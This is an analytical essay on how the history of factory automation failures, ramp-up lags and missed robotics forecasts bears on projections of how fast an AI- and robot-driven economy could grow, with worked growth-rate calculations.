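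An industrial explosion would make this conflict worse. If experiments reduced the number of robots a plant made this month, fewer robots would be available to build next month's, so managers would be tempted to skip the experiments.

Companies with many identical factories can avoid much of the conflict between experimenting and producing. Suppose a week of experiments stops production at one plant and leads to a way to raise output by 1 percent. A company with only that plant needs 100 weeks to make up the lost output, while a company that can apply the result to 50 identical plants needs two weeks.

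AI could speed up the part of learning that depends on engineers. Jovanovic (1995) points out that much of what looks like learning through production comes from costly effort at the start, such as training workers, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment to run. The gains range from a few percent in some individual tasks to tenfold in airframe assembly. AI systems could supply almost unlimited engineering time, and robots running trained models would not need the instruction that new workers do. But some faults, such as worn bearings, appear only after equipment has been in use, and AI systems would still have to wait for them to appear before finding their causes.

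### When demand suddenly jumped

Some industries have grown quickly even when individual plants ramped up slowly. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war or another shock suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. The first two columns of figures show the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The doubling times are calculated from the growth after the shock.

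| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after | How well it fits robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times a year | 2.8 times | 8 months | Well: a complex machine, partly from converted car plants |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months | Fairly well, but output was already growing fast |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | Fairly well, under total mobilization |
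| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months | Poorly for assembly, better for new materials |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | Poorly: a simple, established product |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | Poorly: workshops can assemble them |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Rubber is far above that range, and drones are below it. The drone figure is also hard to believe, because growth of 32 percent a year could not quickly have taken production of these drones from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. The figure probably covers drones of every kind.

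Comparing growth before and after a shock works badly for products that barely existed beforehand, such as humanoid robots today. If a company makes ten robots one year and 100 the next, its tenfold growth is no guide to how fast a mature industry could grow. The growth rates after the shock are more useful. American manufacturers nearly tripled their fighter output each year, and that figure already includes the time their plants spent ramping up.

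The fighter case is therefore good evidence that ramp-ups alone need not prevent robot production from doubling in less than a year. It is much weaker evidence about a whole economy, because aircraft makers could take workers, metal and machine tools from other industries, and governments could give them priority. On the other hand, a company could use capable robots to build more robots, which was not possible with fighter planes.

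Parts of the supply chain that do not exist yet could take years to build. Even with wartime urgency and plenty of government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Robot makers might face a similar delay if they need a new kind of gearbox or a durable skin for robot hands.

### First factories and copies

Most of the famous overautomation failures happened in the first factory of its kind. Hamtramck, Saginaw and Tesla's original Model 3 lines all depended on machines or methods that their owners had never run at full scale. In an industrial explosion, most factories would be copies of earlier ones. If a company built one factory and then 19 copies, the averages that Merrow and colleagues found imply that the 20 factories would together make almost 93 percent of their planned output, even though the first made only 66 percent.

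The table applies their statistical model to three hypothetical plants that process solids and have average difficulty with waste.

| Plant | New steps | Flow equations based on earlier plants | Predicted share of planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of its kind | 4 | 25 percent | 29 percent |
| Copy with one new step | 1 | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| Exact copy | 0 | 100 percent | 93 percent |

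If the early factories failed mainly because they were the first of their kind, forecasters should not expect every factory in an industrial explosion to repeat those failures. The Shanghai factory supports this view, as does NUMMI, which within about two years was nearly as productive as the Toyota plant it copied.

Merrow and colleagues expect later plants to do better only if the first plant is running before engineers finish designing the second, its lessons reach those engineers, and the company avoids adding unproven improvements. GM did not wait for a first plant to be running before designing others, and computer faults held back several of its plants.

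Building a second factory doesn't guarantee success either, since Adidas closed both of its Speed Factories.

The chipmaker Intel has perhaps taken copying further than any other manufacturer. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes how, around 1991, Intel began equipping its production plants exactly like the plant where it had developed the process. Intel did not let engineers improve the process until the new plant was achieving good results at high volume. In Intel's last ramp-up before the policy, the share of usable chips fell when production moved to a new plant. In a later ramp-up under the policy, the share continued from the level the development plant had reached.

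That comparison is between two ramp-ups with different technology and uses a company's own data, so other improvements may have contributed. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the policy and chose not to adopt it. Its drawback is that new factories open with old machines. One equipment supplier complained that Intel used some of the most outdated equipment in the business.

### What if the design keeps changing?

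The argument for building copies of a factory assumes that its design stays worth copying for more than a few months. If AI systems continually redesigned robots and factories, every new plant might include several untested steps, and the industry would always be building first-of-a-kind factories.

Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model of this conflict that separately tracks how good the process is on paper and how well the plant carries it out. They liken a process change to a pianist's move to a harder piece. The new piece may be better music, but the pianist plays it worse at first. A process change can eventually lower production costs while making some of what the plant has learned irrelevant.

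Their most surprising result is that a company may do best to postpone improvements during a ramp-up, even if they cost nothing. This happens when the company understands the process poorly at first, learning is difficult, demand is rising steeply, and the product will soon be obsolete. An industrial explosion would probably meet all four conditions at first. But AI might improve the company's initial understanding and make learning easier, and robot assembly is less sensitive to small changes than chipmaking.

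*Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that only some of a manufacturer's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. It also found that experience faded with time. Software that stored what a plant had learned could prevent some of that loss.

Timing is the harder problem. Suppose a company builds a new kind of factory in eight months, runs it for six to twelve months to find the faults, and then spends another eight months building copies. The copies would start running 22 to 28 months after the company began building the first one. By then, an economy that doubled every year would be 3.6 to 5 times as large. Most companies would not wait that long, so they would have to either copy the new design before they knew it worked or keep copying an older one.

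Whether the older design is the better choice depends on how fast robots improve. Davidson and Hadshar guess at a doubling every one to four years, which would make a design two years newer between 1.4 and four times as good. If that gain applies to a factory's planned output per dollar, a new factory running at 66 percent of plan would make 0.93 times the old design's planned output at the slow end, about the same as a copy of the old design running at 94 percent. At the fast end, it would make 2.6 times the old design's planned output, and even a disastrous first factory, running at 29 percent of plan, would outproduce the copy.

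Continual redesign is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. It would keep factories below their planned output, but a sensible company would redesign a factory only if the new design still made more than the old one. However, companies may misjudge which changes are worth making, as GM and Tesla did. Merrow and colleagues saw no improvement in the accuracy of companies' expectations over about 12 years, partly because many firms kept poor records of earlier projects.

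Better forecasts were possible even then. The study's model used only four facts about each plant, which engineers could estimate from an early diagram of the process. Its predictions came within about ten percentage points of actual output for three-quarters of the plants. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Merrow and colleagues fitted it to those same plants. An AI system with records from thousands of ramp-ups should be able to do at least as well, and could identify which new steps a company should leave for the next factory.

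## How much should past failures count against forecasts of far more capable machines?

Merrow and colleagues could predict a new plant's output because they had records from dozens of earlier ones. Nobody has such records for factories run by AI, so forecasters have to choose a different reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. A couple renovating their kitchen, for example, could estimate the cost from how far their neighbors went over budget. That estimate would probably be more accurate than one based only on their own list of costs, because it would include problems that nobody plans for.

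The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. Only two or three past cases may closely resemble the new one, and widening the class adds cases that mostly resemble it less. For factories run by AI, different choices lead to forecasts of almost certain failure, slow success or very fast success.

### Which past cases resemble a factory run by AI?

Skeptics usually start from showcase plants. The six best-known failures are GM's plants at Saginaw and Hamtramck, Tesla's Model 3 production, Adidas's two Speed Factories and the Craftsman plant in Texas. None became the automated plant its owner had planned. The list is arguable, because only Tesla and GM, at Saginaw, clearly aimed for production without people on the line, and Hamtramck had a large workforce from the start.

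Factory automation as a whole has a much better record. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens describes an engine plant that Ford opened in Cleveland in 1951. A line almost 400 meters long carried out hundreds of operations on engine blocks, with one supervisor and two maintenance workers. At Daimler-Benz, machines already did an estimated 60 to 80 percent of machining steps by the Second World War. Assembly at both companies' plants remained largely manual in that period. A forecaster who used all factory automation as the reference class would expect automation to keep working, one kind of task at a time, and to reach final assembly last.

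In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They argue that such technologies take decades to change an economy because organizations have to reorganize their work around them, which implies that automation will succeed, but late. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they had rearranged their buildings.

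Binder expects AI systems to spread through the economy as newly arrived skilled workers would, not as cars or trains did. An employer can give a new worker an existing job, with existing tools, on the first day. Binder also points out that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. That is weak evidence about robots, since anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, while a factory has to buy, install and maintain a robot.

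*AI 2027* uses wartime industry as a precedent. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by someone who worked on the scenario, cites Willow Run, a bomber factory in Michigan. Three years after the government asked Ford to build it, the plant was finishing a bomber every hour. The essay's author doubts that even superintelligent AI could do the same in one year, but admits to having only "vague heuristics" to set against the scenario team's research. Willow Run is a good precedent for building a factory quickly but not for running one without people, because Ford's ability to staff factories helped it move so fast.

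### Dated predictions and their results

Experts have been predicting automatic factories for half a century, and many of their dates have passed. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a survey of production engineers from around the world, whose median forecast was that whole plants would be fully automated and controlled by a central computer by 1985. GM did not start production at Saginaw until 1986, and the plant never ran without people. Lights-out production at FANUC, one of the few real examples, dates from 2001, according to the engineering magazine Machine Design.

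The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers between rounds. Baudin dismisses this as "subjective group-think". A workshop at the US National Bureau of Standards used the same method in the late 1970s, with mixed results. Participants expected robots that could recognize shapes to be on sale by 1983. This was about right, since *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) reported that such vision systems were approaching the market. The robot makers at the workshop thought that robots might assemble small parts economically within two to five years. The average forecast for US robot shipments in 1990 was 12,200, but one participant objected that all past estimates had been far too high and that these probably were too.

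Expectations rose further once robots became fashionable. In 1982 the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers published a Delphi study that drew on up to 60 experts, most of them from companies that used robots. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, calculated from the answers that Americans would buy about 33,000 robots in 1990. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, customers ordered 1,236 robots in the third quarter of 1990, an annual rate of about 4,900, or 15 percent of the forecast.

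Sales figures suggest a similar shortfall. The United States imported $181 million of robots in 1989. Imports made up at least 63 percent of the market, so the whole market was worth at most $290 million. The Delphi panel had expected it to reach almost $2 billion in 1990.

Hunt and Hunt's forecast was more careful. They were trying to calm a public debate in which some writers predicted 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots in American factories by 1990, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982. If companies had bought 5,000 a year for those eight years, the total would have reached 47,000, just below the range.

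Hunt and Hunt were also cautious about GM's plan to go from 17 assembly robots in 1980 to 5,000 in 1990. They inferred that the plan depended on new technology or a reorganized factory floor, because GM meant to install about three-quarters of the robots after 1985. Machines were still doing almost no final assembly in the early 1990s.

Weak demand explains part of the shortfall in the United States. The Commerce Department reports that American manufacturers had plenty of workers who cost less than robots, while early American robots were often too complicated and failed to deliver the productivity buyers expected. In Japan, where labor was scarce, robots of the same generation spread much faster. The president of GMFanuc, a robot maker, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Japan sold almost as many robots in a year as American companies had ever installed. The American forecasts were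 therefore wrong about economics as well as what robots could do.

Ayres and Miller looked much further ahead and thought it conceivable that by 2025 robots would replace almost all manufacturing operatives, the workers who run machines and assemble products. In 2025 the United States still had 31 manufacturing employees for every industrial robot. But they claimed only that this was conceivable, and they were right that the change would take more than twenty years.

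Recent forecasts are harder to check because their wording is loose. The research firm Gartner predicted that 60 percent of manufacturers would have more than two completely lights-out processes by 2025. Dassault Systèmes, which sells manufacturing software, presented this on its page *Gartner Report* as lights-out production becoming a reality. But a company needed these processes in only one of its facilities, according to the Manufacturing Leadership Council. The consultancy EY says many manufacturers in advanced economies can run two such processes, typically high-volume tasks in purchasing or packaging. A company could therefore meet Gartner's definition with three fully automated packaging processes at one facility.

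There is no good count of how many companies reached three lights-out processes, and the closest surveys are discouraging. *Lights-Out Factories?* (McKendrick 2024) reports that only about 7 percent of manufacturers said they had digitized their factory operations extensively. Gartner (2025) surveyed 128 manufacturing and supply-chain leaders that May and found that two-thirds of organizations were not pursuing the redesign that advanced automation requires. A company could have three lights-out processes without meeting either survey's standard, so the forecast may have come true in its weakest sense. Open's *Inside China's dark factories* has since inflated the forecast into a claim that 60 percent of the world's manufacturers will adopt some form of dark factory by 2026, which is almost certainly false.

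In December 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that at least one carmaker would have fully automated vehicle assembly by 2030, and counted 12 of the top 25 carmakers as already testing advanced robots. *Robot-only car factories could be here by 2030* (Mulach, 2026) reports that analysts at Warburg Research agree, and that Gartner expects the first such line in the United States or China. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Experts Predict Fully Robotic Car Factories by 2030* overstates the forecast by describing whole factories that need no human labor. Gartner's announcement covers only assembly and mentions new jobs in robot maintenance.

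Gartner also expects only 5 percent of carmakers to still be increasing their AI investment strongly by 2029, down from more than 95 percent. The two predictions are compatible, because one determined company would be enough to fulfil the 2030 forecast. Carmakers themselves expect less. Smy, a motoring journalist, quotes the production chief of Mercedes-Benz as expecting "at least some humanoid robots in production" around 2030. Hyundai hopes to extend its humanoids' work to assembly by 2030, which would leave it no time to automate a whole line by then.

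| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that recognize shapes on sale (NBS) | 1983 | About right |
| Complete plants under full automation (survey quoted by Baudin) | 1985 | Missed |
| 12,200 robots a year in the United States (NBS) | 1990 | About 4,900 |
| 33,000 robots a year in the United States (Michigan study, calculated by Hunt and Hunt) | 1990 | About 4,900 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 robots in American factories (Hunt and Hunt) | 1990 | Probably just short |
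| Robots in almost all operatives' jobs, as a possibility (Ayres and Miller) | 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| More than two lights-out processes at 60 percent of manufacturers (Gartner) | 2025 | Unknown, and a low bar |
| Fully automated assembly at one carmaker or more (Gartner) | 2030 | Not yet due |

Some predictions are hard to score because they give no date by which they would have failed. One is Frey and Osborne's well-known 2013 estimate, cited by Krzywdzinski (2020), that assembly workers' jobs had a 98 percent probability of automation. A WardsAuto writer who predicted in June 1985 that the traditional assembly line was "on the way to the slaughterhouse" later called that forecast not quite the dumbest thing they had ever written.

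The experts were most accurate about when a component would be available and least accurate about when factories would no longer need people. Today's forecasts of worker-free plants therefore deserve less confidence, even if the forecasts about AI models turn out to be accurate.

### "This time the machines can see"

Skeptics can fairly say that machines with vision have been promised before. At the NBS workshop, Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute predicted that by 1982 advanced vision would suit most of the major areas of automation. Ayres and Miller expected the next generation of robots to use vision for inspection and assembly. In their small 1981 survey, companies estimated that robots with basic senses could do 30 percent of assemblers' jobs, compared with 10 percent for robots without them. Vision systems arrived more or less on schedule, but people went on doing nearly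 all final assembly in car plants. Someone who said in 1982 that the new machines were different from the old ones would have been correct, but the difference was not enough to automate the factories.

Those systems had very poor vision, however. Rosen was describing a camera with 128 by 128 pixels, and affordable software could handle only black-and-white images without shades of gray. The workshop judged that picking a part out of a bin would cost too much. Ayres and Miller observed that any normal child could follow the instruction to put a nut on a screw, while a robot needed someone to specify every movement. Xiaomi's robots now do part of that job with learned control. The disappointments of the 1980s are therefore poor evidence about machines that see as well as people do, though they are better evidence that experts can mistake a real improvement for one that is large enough.

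Binder, Todd and Kokotajlo forecast the effects of a machine that can replace a worker, not just a robot with better vision. Binder describes artificial general intelligence as AI that could take on a task as a skilled employee or contractor would, and do it competently at a competitive cost. With older automation, a company had to design a separate system for each job. Tesla's conveyor network could only move parts around one factory, and when it failed, Tesla had to tear it out. If a general-purpose robot fails at one station, the company can put a person there the same afternoon and use the robot somewhere else. Failures would cost less, so companies could afford many more attempts.

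This is a good argument, but much of its force comes from how it defines the machines. If they do human work competently and at a competitive cost, a company cannot overautomate with them, regardless of what happened at GM. The past failures are then little evidence of how fast an economy of such machines would grow. They still matter for judging when such machines exist and whether managers will correctly recognize when they do. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to general intelligence and that he has tried to automate his own job without success.

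Companies are also unlikely to wait for a machine that can do everything as well as a worker. They will buy robots that match people at sorting parts but are worse at fitting hoses, and some managers will use them for both. GM and Tesla made that kind of mistake, and it is most tempting while machines are improving quickly.

### The successes nobody talks about

A list of famous cases is biased toward failures. People remember the robots that painted each other, but few outside the industry know that three people ran Ford's engine-block line. Machine Design mentions a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robots make electric razors and nine people check quality. When automation works for long enough, people stop thinking of it as automation, so they rarely cite successes like the welding robots in modern body shops as evidence against the skeptics.

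Other biases make automation look better than it has been. Companies publicize new plants but say little when they remove a machine. We know that plants were removing tire-mounting equipment in the early 1990s only because MacDuffie and Pil surveyed them. Willow Run is also a famous case, chosen because it went well. Without a complete list of attempts, nobody can say which bias is larger, but the six showcase failures, taken alone, almost certainly make automation look worse than it has been.

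Adding successes to the record improves a forecast only if they resemble the plant in question. An engine block is rigid and arrives in the same position every time, so Ford's engine line in Cleveland is little evidence of whether machines can fit seats and wiring. The record still contains no plant that does the final assembly of cars without people.

### Putting a number on it

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of class matters. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of success from a short record. It assumes that every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 percent, seemed equally likely before the first attempt, and that all the attempts are of the same kind. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

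(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, six failures in six attempts give the next attempt a one in eight chance of success, or 12.5 percent. The estimate is above zero because even if such plants succeeded one time in ten, six attempts in a row would all fail more than half the time.

The estimate depends on which cases count. If only Saginaw and Tesla do, because only they clearly aimed to do without people, their two failures give a 25 percent chance of success. That is higher than the estimate from the original six only because two failures are less evidence than six. Adding Ford's engine-block line, FANUC and Philips to the original six, as three successes, gives a chance of 4 in 11, or 36 percent.

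All these figures assume that the next factory belongs with the old ones. Let q be the probability that its machines differ in kind, meaning that they can do the plant's tasks about as well and as cheaply as people. Let a be the chance that the factory then succeeds, and b the chance if its machines are of the old kind. The overall chance of success is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose q is 50 percent and a is 80 percent, both only illustrative, and b is the 12.5 percent from Laplace's rule. The new machines then contribute 40 percentage points and the old kind about 6, for a total of 46 percent. The next table varies q and a.

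| Chance that the machines differ in kind (q) | If they then succeed 60 percent of the time | 80 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 17 percent | 19 percent | 21 percent |
| 30 percent | 27 percent | 33 percent | 37 percent |
| 50 percent | 36 percent | 46 percent | 54 percent |
| 70 percent | 46 percent | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| 90 percent | 55 percent | 73 percent | 87 percent |

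With a at 80 percent, raising q from 10 to 90 percent moves the answer from 19 to 73 percent. With q at 50 percent, raising a from 60 to 95 percent moves it only from 36 to 54 percent. Per percentage point, q has about a third more influence than a in the middle of the table, but q matters more mainly because people disagree about it much more than they do about a. Someone who accepts that a robot can do everything a worker can will probably also accept that the factory would work.

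Even if machines of the old kind had no chance at all, the six failures would lower the estimate only from 46 to 40 percent. They also don't help a forecaster choose a value for q, because the earlier plants would have failed whether or not a new kind of machine was coming decades later.

The record of predictions is more useful for estimating q. A skeptic could count four occasions when experts or companies thought the machines were good enough: the 1975 survey, the NBS workshop, GM in the 1980s and Tesla in 2016. None was right about factories without people, so Laplace's rule gives a one in six chance that the next such claim will be right. With q at 17 percent, the factory's chance of success is 24 percent. This is too pessimistic because today's claims have better support than the earlier ones, since robots with learned control already work on a few car lines. But those robots mostly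 load and carry parts, so one in six might be too high for a company that ordered a whole assembly line of them today.

That makes q meaningless without a date. It could reasonably be 10 percent for a plant designed around the robots of 2026 and well over 50 percent for one designed ten years later, if robots keep improving. Two people who seem to disagree about whether the machines differ in kind may just be thinking of different years.

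Starting from 50 percent, one success in a fair trial would raise q to 86 percent, and one failure would lower it to 19 percent, if the 80 and 12.5 percent figures are right. A failure would count for less if something like a parts shortage could explain it.

Forecasts like Gartner's for 2030 would come true if just one of many attempts succeeded. If each of the 12 carmakers now testing advanced robots tried to build a fully automated line, Laplace's rule would give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded, even after six failures and without allowing for better machines. That figure is far too high if the attempts share a weakness, because if all 12 companies bought robots that couldn't fit a wire harness, they would all fail.

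## How do the forecasts change when factory history is put into the calculation?

If every new factory started as slowly as Tesla's Berlin plant and then made only 66 percent of its planned output, a fully automated economy that reinvested everything would double in about 1.9 years. The 66 percent figure comes from the plants with new process steps that Merrow and colleagues studied. *The AI industrial explosion* gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months without lags or shortfalls. Including them slightly more than doubles that time, but the economy would still grow far faster than any economy ever has.

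Past failures to fully automate factories suggest that full automation could come later than forecasters expect, and that new factories could take longer to start producing and keep producing less than planned. A later start would delay every date in the forecast by the same amount, while a longer lag or lower output would slow each doubling for as long as the problem lasted.

### The cost of waiting

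An economy whose only capital is one kind of machine would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year if new machines started work immediately. This is Binder's rate for plants that run day and night, before he allows for lags, consumption or more expensive mining and energy.

Now suppose each machine stands idle for L years before it starts. The machines that start work today come from the economy of L years ago, which was smaller. At a growth rate of g, it was e^(−gL) times its present size, so

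g = 0.79 × e^(−gL)

The growth rate is on both sides of the equation because a given delay reduces growth more in a fast-growing economy. The equation can be solved by repeatedly putting each result back into the right-hand side. With a one-year lag, putting in 0.79 gives 0.36, putting in 0.36 gives 0.55, and further rounds settle at 0.49.

*The AI industrial explosion* uses separate lags for equipment and structures. Equipment and structures have about equal weight in the fastest-growing economy, so the simple equation can use the average of their lags. Its results are within about 0.01 of the full model's.

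| Equipment lag | Structure lag | Full model, growth per year | Simple equation, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 years | 1 year | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 years | 2 years | 0.46 | 0.45 |

### Factories that make less than planned

The simplest way to allow for low output is to multiply 0.79 by the share of planned output that factories achieve. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

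| Lag | All of planned output | 66 percent | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Half a year | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| One year | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Two years | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Halving output slows growth as much as a lag of about 21 months.

Reducing the 0.79 growth rate in proportion to output understates the damage, because that rate is net of replacements for worn-out machines, which don't fall with output. *The AI industrial explosion* puts depreciation at 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures, or 6 to 12 percent for an equal mix. At 8 percent, 100 machines make 87 new ones a year, eight of which are replacements. If output halves, they make 43 or 44 but still need eight replacements, so the growth rate falls to about 0.36 rather than 0.40. With a one-year lag, the doubling time is then 2.7 years instead of 2.4. On the same assumptions,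 the economy would stop growing only if its factories made less than about 9 percent of what their owners planned.

The effect on growth also depends on why output is low. In a hypothetical example, a plant turns $50 of materials into $100 of goods each day, which leaves $50 for new capital. If the plant is stopped half the time, it turns $25 of materials into $50 of goods, which leaves $25. If it runs all day but scraps half of what it makes, it uses $50 of materials to make $50 of usable goods, which leaves nothing. A stopped line like Hamtramck's therefore slows growth less than a line that keeps producing faulty cars, although a plant can usually repair or recycle some of the faulty cars.

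### Which values come from the record?

The lag in these calculations has to include the production a plant loses during its ramp-up. A plant that makes half its planned output for a year, and all of it from then on, loses six months of production, which is roughly equivalent to a six-month lag. The columns for low output should then cover only shortfalls that persist after the ramp-up, or the calculation would count the ramp-up losses twice.

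If production rose steadily between Tesla's announced milestones, its Berlin factory made about two months' worth of planned output in its first 11 months, and so lost about nine months. For a plant that takes a year to build, the average wait is six months for structures and perhaps one month for equipment, or three and a half months overall. Adding Berlin's nine months gives a lag of just over a year.

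The Shanghai factory supports a lag closer to half a year. It was built in less than six months, which implies an average wait of about two months, and it probably lost less than six months of production during ramp-up. The two-year lag is an illustration. Even if every plant took two years to build, each would also have to lose nearly a year and a half of production for the average lag to reach two years.

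With Binder's own lags, which average three and a half months, the simple equation gives a doubling time of just over a year. If every plant in the economy ramped up like the one in Berlin, the doubling time would rise to about 1.4 years.

There is also evidence for the 66 percent column, but only for plants with new process steps. Plants without new steps averaged 94 percent, which adds less than a month to any doubling time in the first column. The case of half of planned output is also illustrative. Nearly a quarter of the plants that Merrow and colleagues studied did that badly or worse, but there is no evidence in the record that the average plant in a whole economy would. Doubling times would be close to the first column in an economy that mostly copied proven factories, and closer to the second if designs changed with every generation.

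How much a shortfall matters also depends on what the owners planned. *The AI industrial explosion* gives a growth rate of 1.26 if robots keep every plant running all 168 hours of the week. Owners who planned for nonstop operation and achieved about 65 percent of it would be back at 0.79. A forecaster who starts from 0.79 may therefore have allowed for much of the shortfall already. However, the owners in Merrow and colleagues' study presumably planned for some downtime.

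The examples below delay the start date by three years. This figure is also illustrative, but it isn't excessive, given that Musk's date for large numbers of useful Optimus robots moved back by about two years between January 2025 and December 2026.

### Ten years after full automation

The next table shows how many times larger the economy would be ten years after the date a forecaster expected full automation. In the "late" columns, growth begins three years after that date.

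| Lag | Planned output, on time | Planned output, late | Half of planned output, on time | Half of planned output, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 250 | 52 | 16 |
| Half a year | 360 | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| One year | 130 | 30 | 19 | 8 |
| Two years | 42 | 14 | 11 | 5 |

The largest numbers are not realistic forecasts, because they assume that people consume none of the growth, that oil never runs short, and that the economy starts with the right mix of industries. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time because the mix is wrong, and that alone amounts to a delay of roughly three years. Consumption would slow growth further. With 66 percent of planned output and a one-year lag, the doubling time would rise from 1.9 to about 3.3 years if people consumed half of what they could otherwise reinvest.

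The table is more useful for comparing the effects of the three changes. Even with the worst combination, the economy becomes about five times larger in a decade, while an economy growing at 3 percent a year expands by about a third. If machines could do all the work, bad factories alone could not bring growth down close to its ordinary rate.

A late start reduces output more than slow growth does at first, but less later on. Suppose one economy starts on time, but its factories have a one-year lag and make 66 percent of planned output. A second starts three years late, but its factories have a half-year lag and make all of their planned output. The first stays ahead for almost eight years, when both are about 17 times their original size. After that, the second pulls away. For someone preparing for the first few doublings, the start date therefore matters more than the exact growth rate.

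The problems in new factories might also be temporary. Suppose the economy that started on time struggles for three years before its factories become as good as the other's. It would end up about 14 months behind an economy that had good factories from the start, but the gap would then stop growing. This seems the most likely way for factory history to repeat, because the first robot-run factories would be the least familiar. The slowdown would last longer only if companies kept replacing their factory designs before learning to run them.

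### Could better methods make up the difference?

Binder estimated how far new production methods could raise growth above his headline figure, counting only those that companies use now or have used before. The rates below include lags, which he shortens because he assumes AI can match the fastest construction demonstrated so far.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
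| Those of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices, driver's cabs and other things only people need | 0.88 | 9 to 10 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labor per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | About 6 months |
| Adding the best methods since 1947, but without the separate change in labor per machine | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4 to 5 months |

Overall, he puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, for a doubling time of four to eight months.

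The older methods help because American companies spent seven decades replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each ton of steel. Once robot labor is cheap, equipment limits growth, so the 1947 mill becomes the better design.

Binder is most confident about the gain from removing offices and other things that only people need, and this gain is also the easiest to believe. The gains from management are modest. The best plants in a typical industry get about 50 percent more from their inputs than the average plant, but he assumes that AI can close only a third of that gap. The gain from shorter-lived equipment is the most doubtful, because his upper limits on how much cheaper each kind could be made are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

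If better methods doubled the rate before lags from 0.79 to 1.58, and factories made half of their planned output, the two changes would cancel out. If factories instead made 66 percent of their planned output, with the same doubled rate and a one-year lag, the economy would double in about 1.2 years. That matches the headline forecast for 2017 methods, which includes mining costs and short lags but no ramp-up. A forecaster could therefore accept much of the factory record and still forecast a doubling time of about a year.

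But companies couldn't adopt better methods without building unfamiliar factories. A steel mill that combined a layout from 1947 with robots would be the first of its kind, even if every process in it was old. A slow ramp-up would also take a larger share of lifetime output from short-lived equipment. A machine that lasts three years and runs at half its planned output for the first year loses a sixth of its lifetime production, while one that lasts thirty years loses a sixtieth. The optimistic and pessimistic adjustments are therefore partly linked, and a forecaster should be wary of counting the gains from better methods without the losses during ramp-up.

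Binder's revised lags partly answer this objection. They include extra commissioning time in 19 industries, such as metals, chemicals, chipmaking and electric power. But he bases them on the fastest known cases, which don't include Berlin.

Lags also offset a larger share of the gains as growth speeds up. Doubling the growth rate before lags raises actual growth by 65 percent with a half-year lag, but by only 44 percent with a two-year lag.

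The effect is extreme in a later part of *The AI industrial explosion*, which considers how quickly an energy system could produce the energy needed to build another like it. Binder's design uses thin solar panels that last only a year, with storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission. Counting the energy needed to build the factories, the system could double in 13 days without lags, or 16 days with the very short lags he assumes. If the factories instead took half a year to start producing, the simple equation gives a doubling time of about ten weeks. Halving their output as well would raise that only to 14 weeks, because at such speeds the wait for factories to start producing is the main limit on growth.

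A long lag would also delay the physical economy's use of new technology. Epoch AI quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as expecting a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Even if they did, a one-year lag would mean that the first factories to use such a technology started producing a year after companies committed to building them.

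### Failed plants and late suppliers

The equation treats every factory as average, so it leaves out projects that fail completely. Including them would lengthen the doubling time modestly. With a half-year lag, it would rise from about 1.2 years to 1.3 if a tenth of all investment went into plants that never produced anything, and to about 1.5 if a quarter did. Companies could reduce the loss by reusing some of the equipment, as Tesla did when it built its assembly line in a tent.

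When an entire industry copies one factory design, failures become rarer but larger. A flaw in that design could waste most of a year's investment in the industry, rather than the investment in one factory. If this happened across the economy, growth would stop for about a year and then resume. The delay would happen only once unless companies repeated the mistake with the next design.

Suppliers are a harder problem, because a factory can work perfectly and still lack the parts it needs. Many parts are custom-made, such as the Trent 900 engine that Rolls-Royce developed for the Airbus A380. Binder's model requires the economy as a whole to produce enough of each type of good, but it doesn't track whether a particular supplier delivers the right part to a particular plant.

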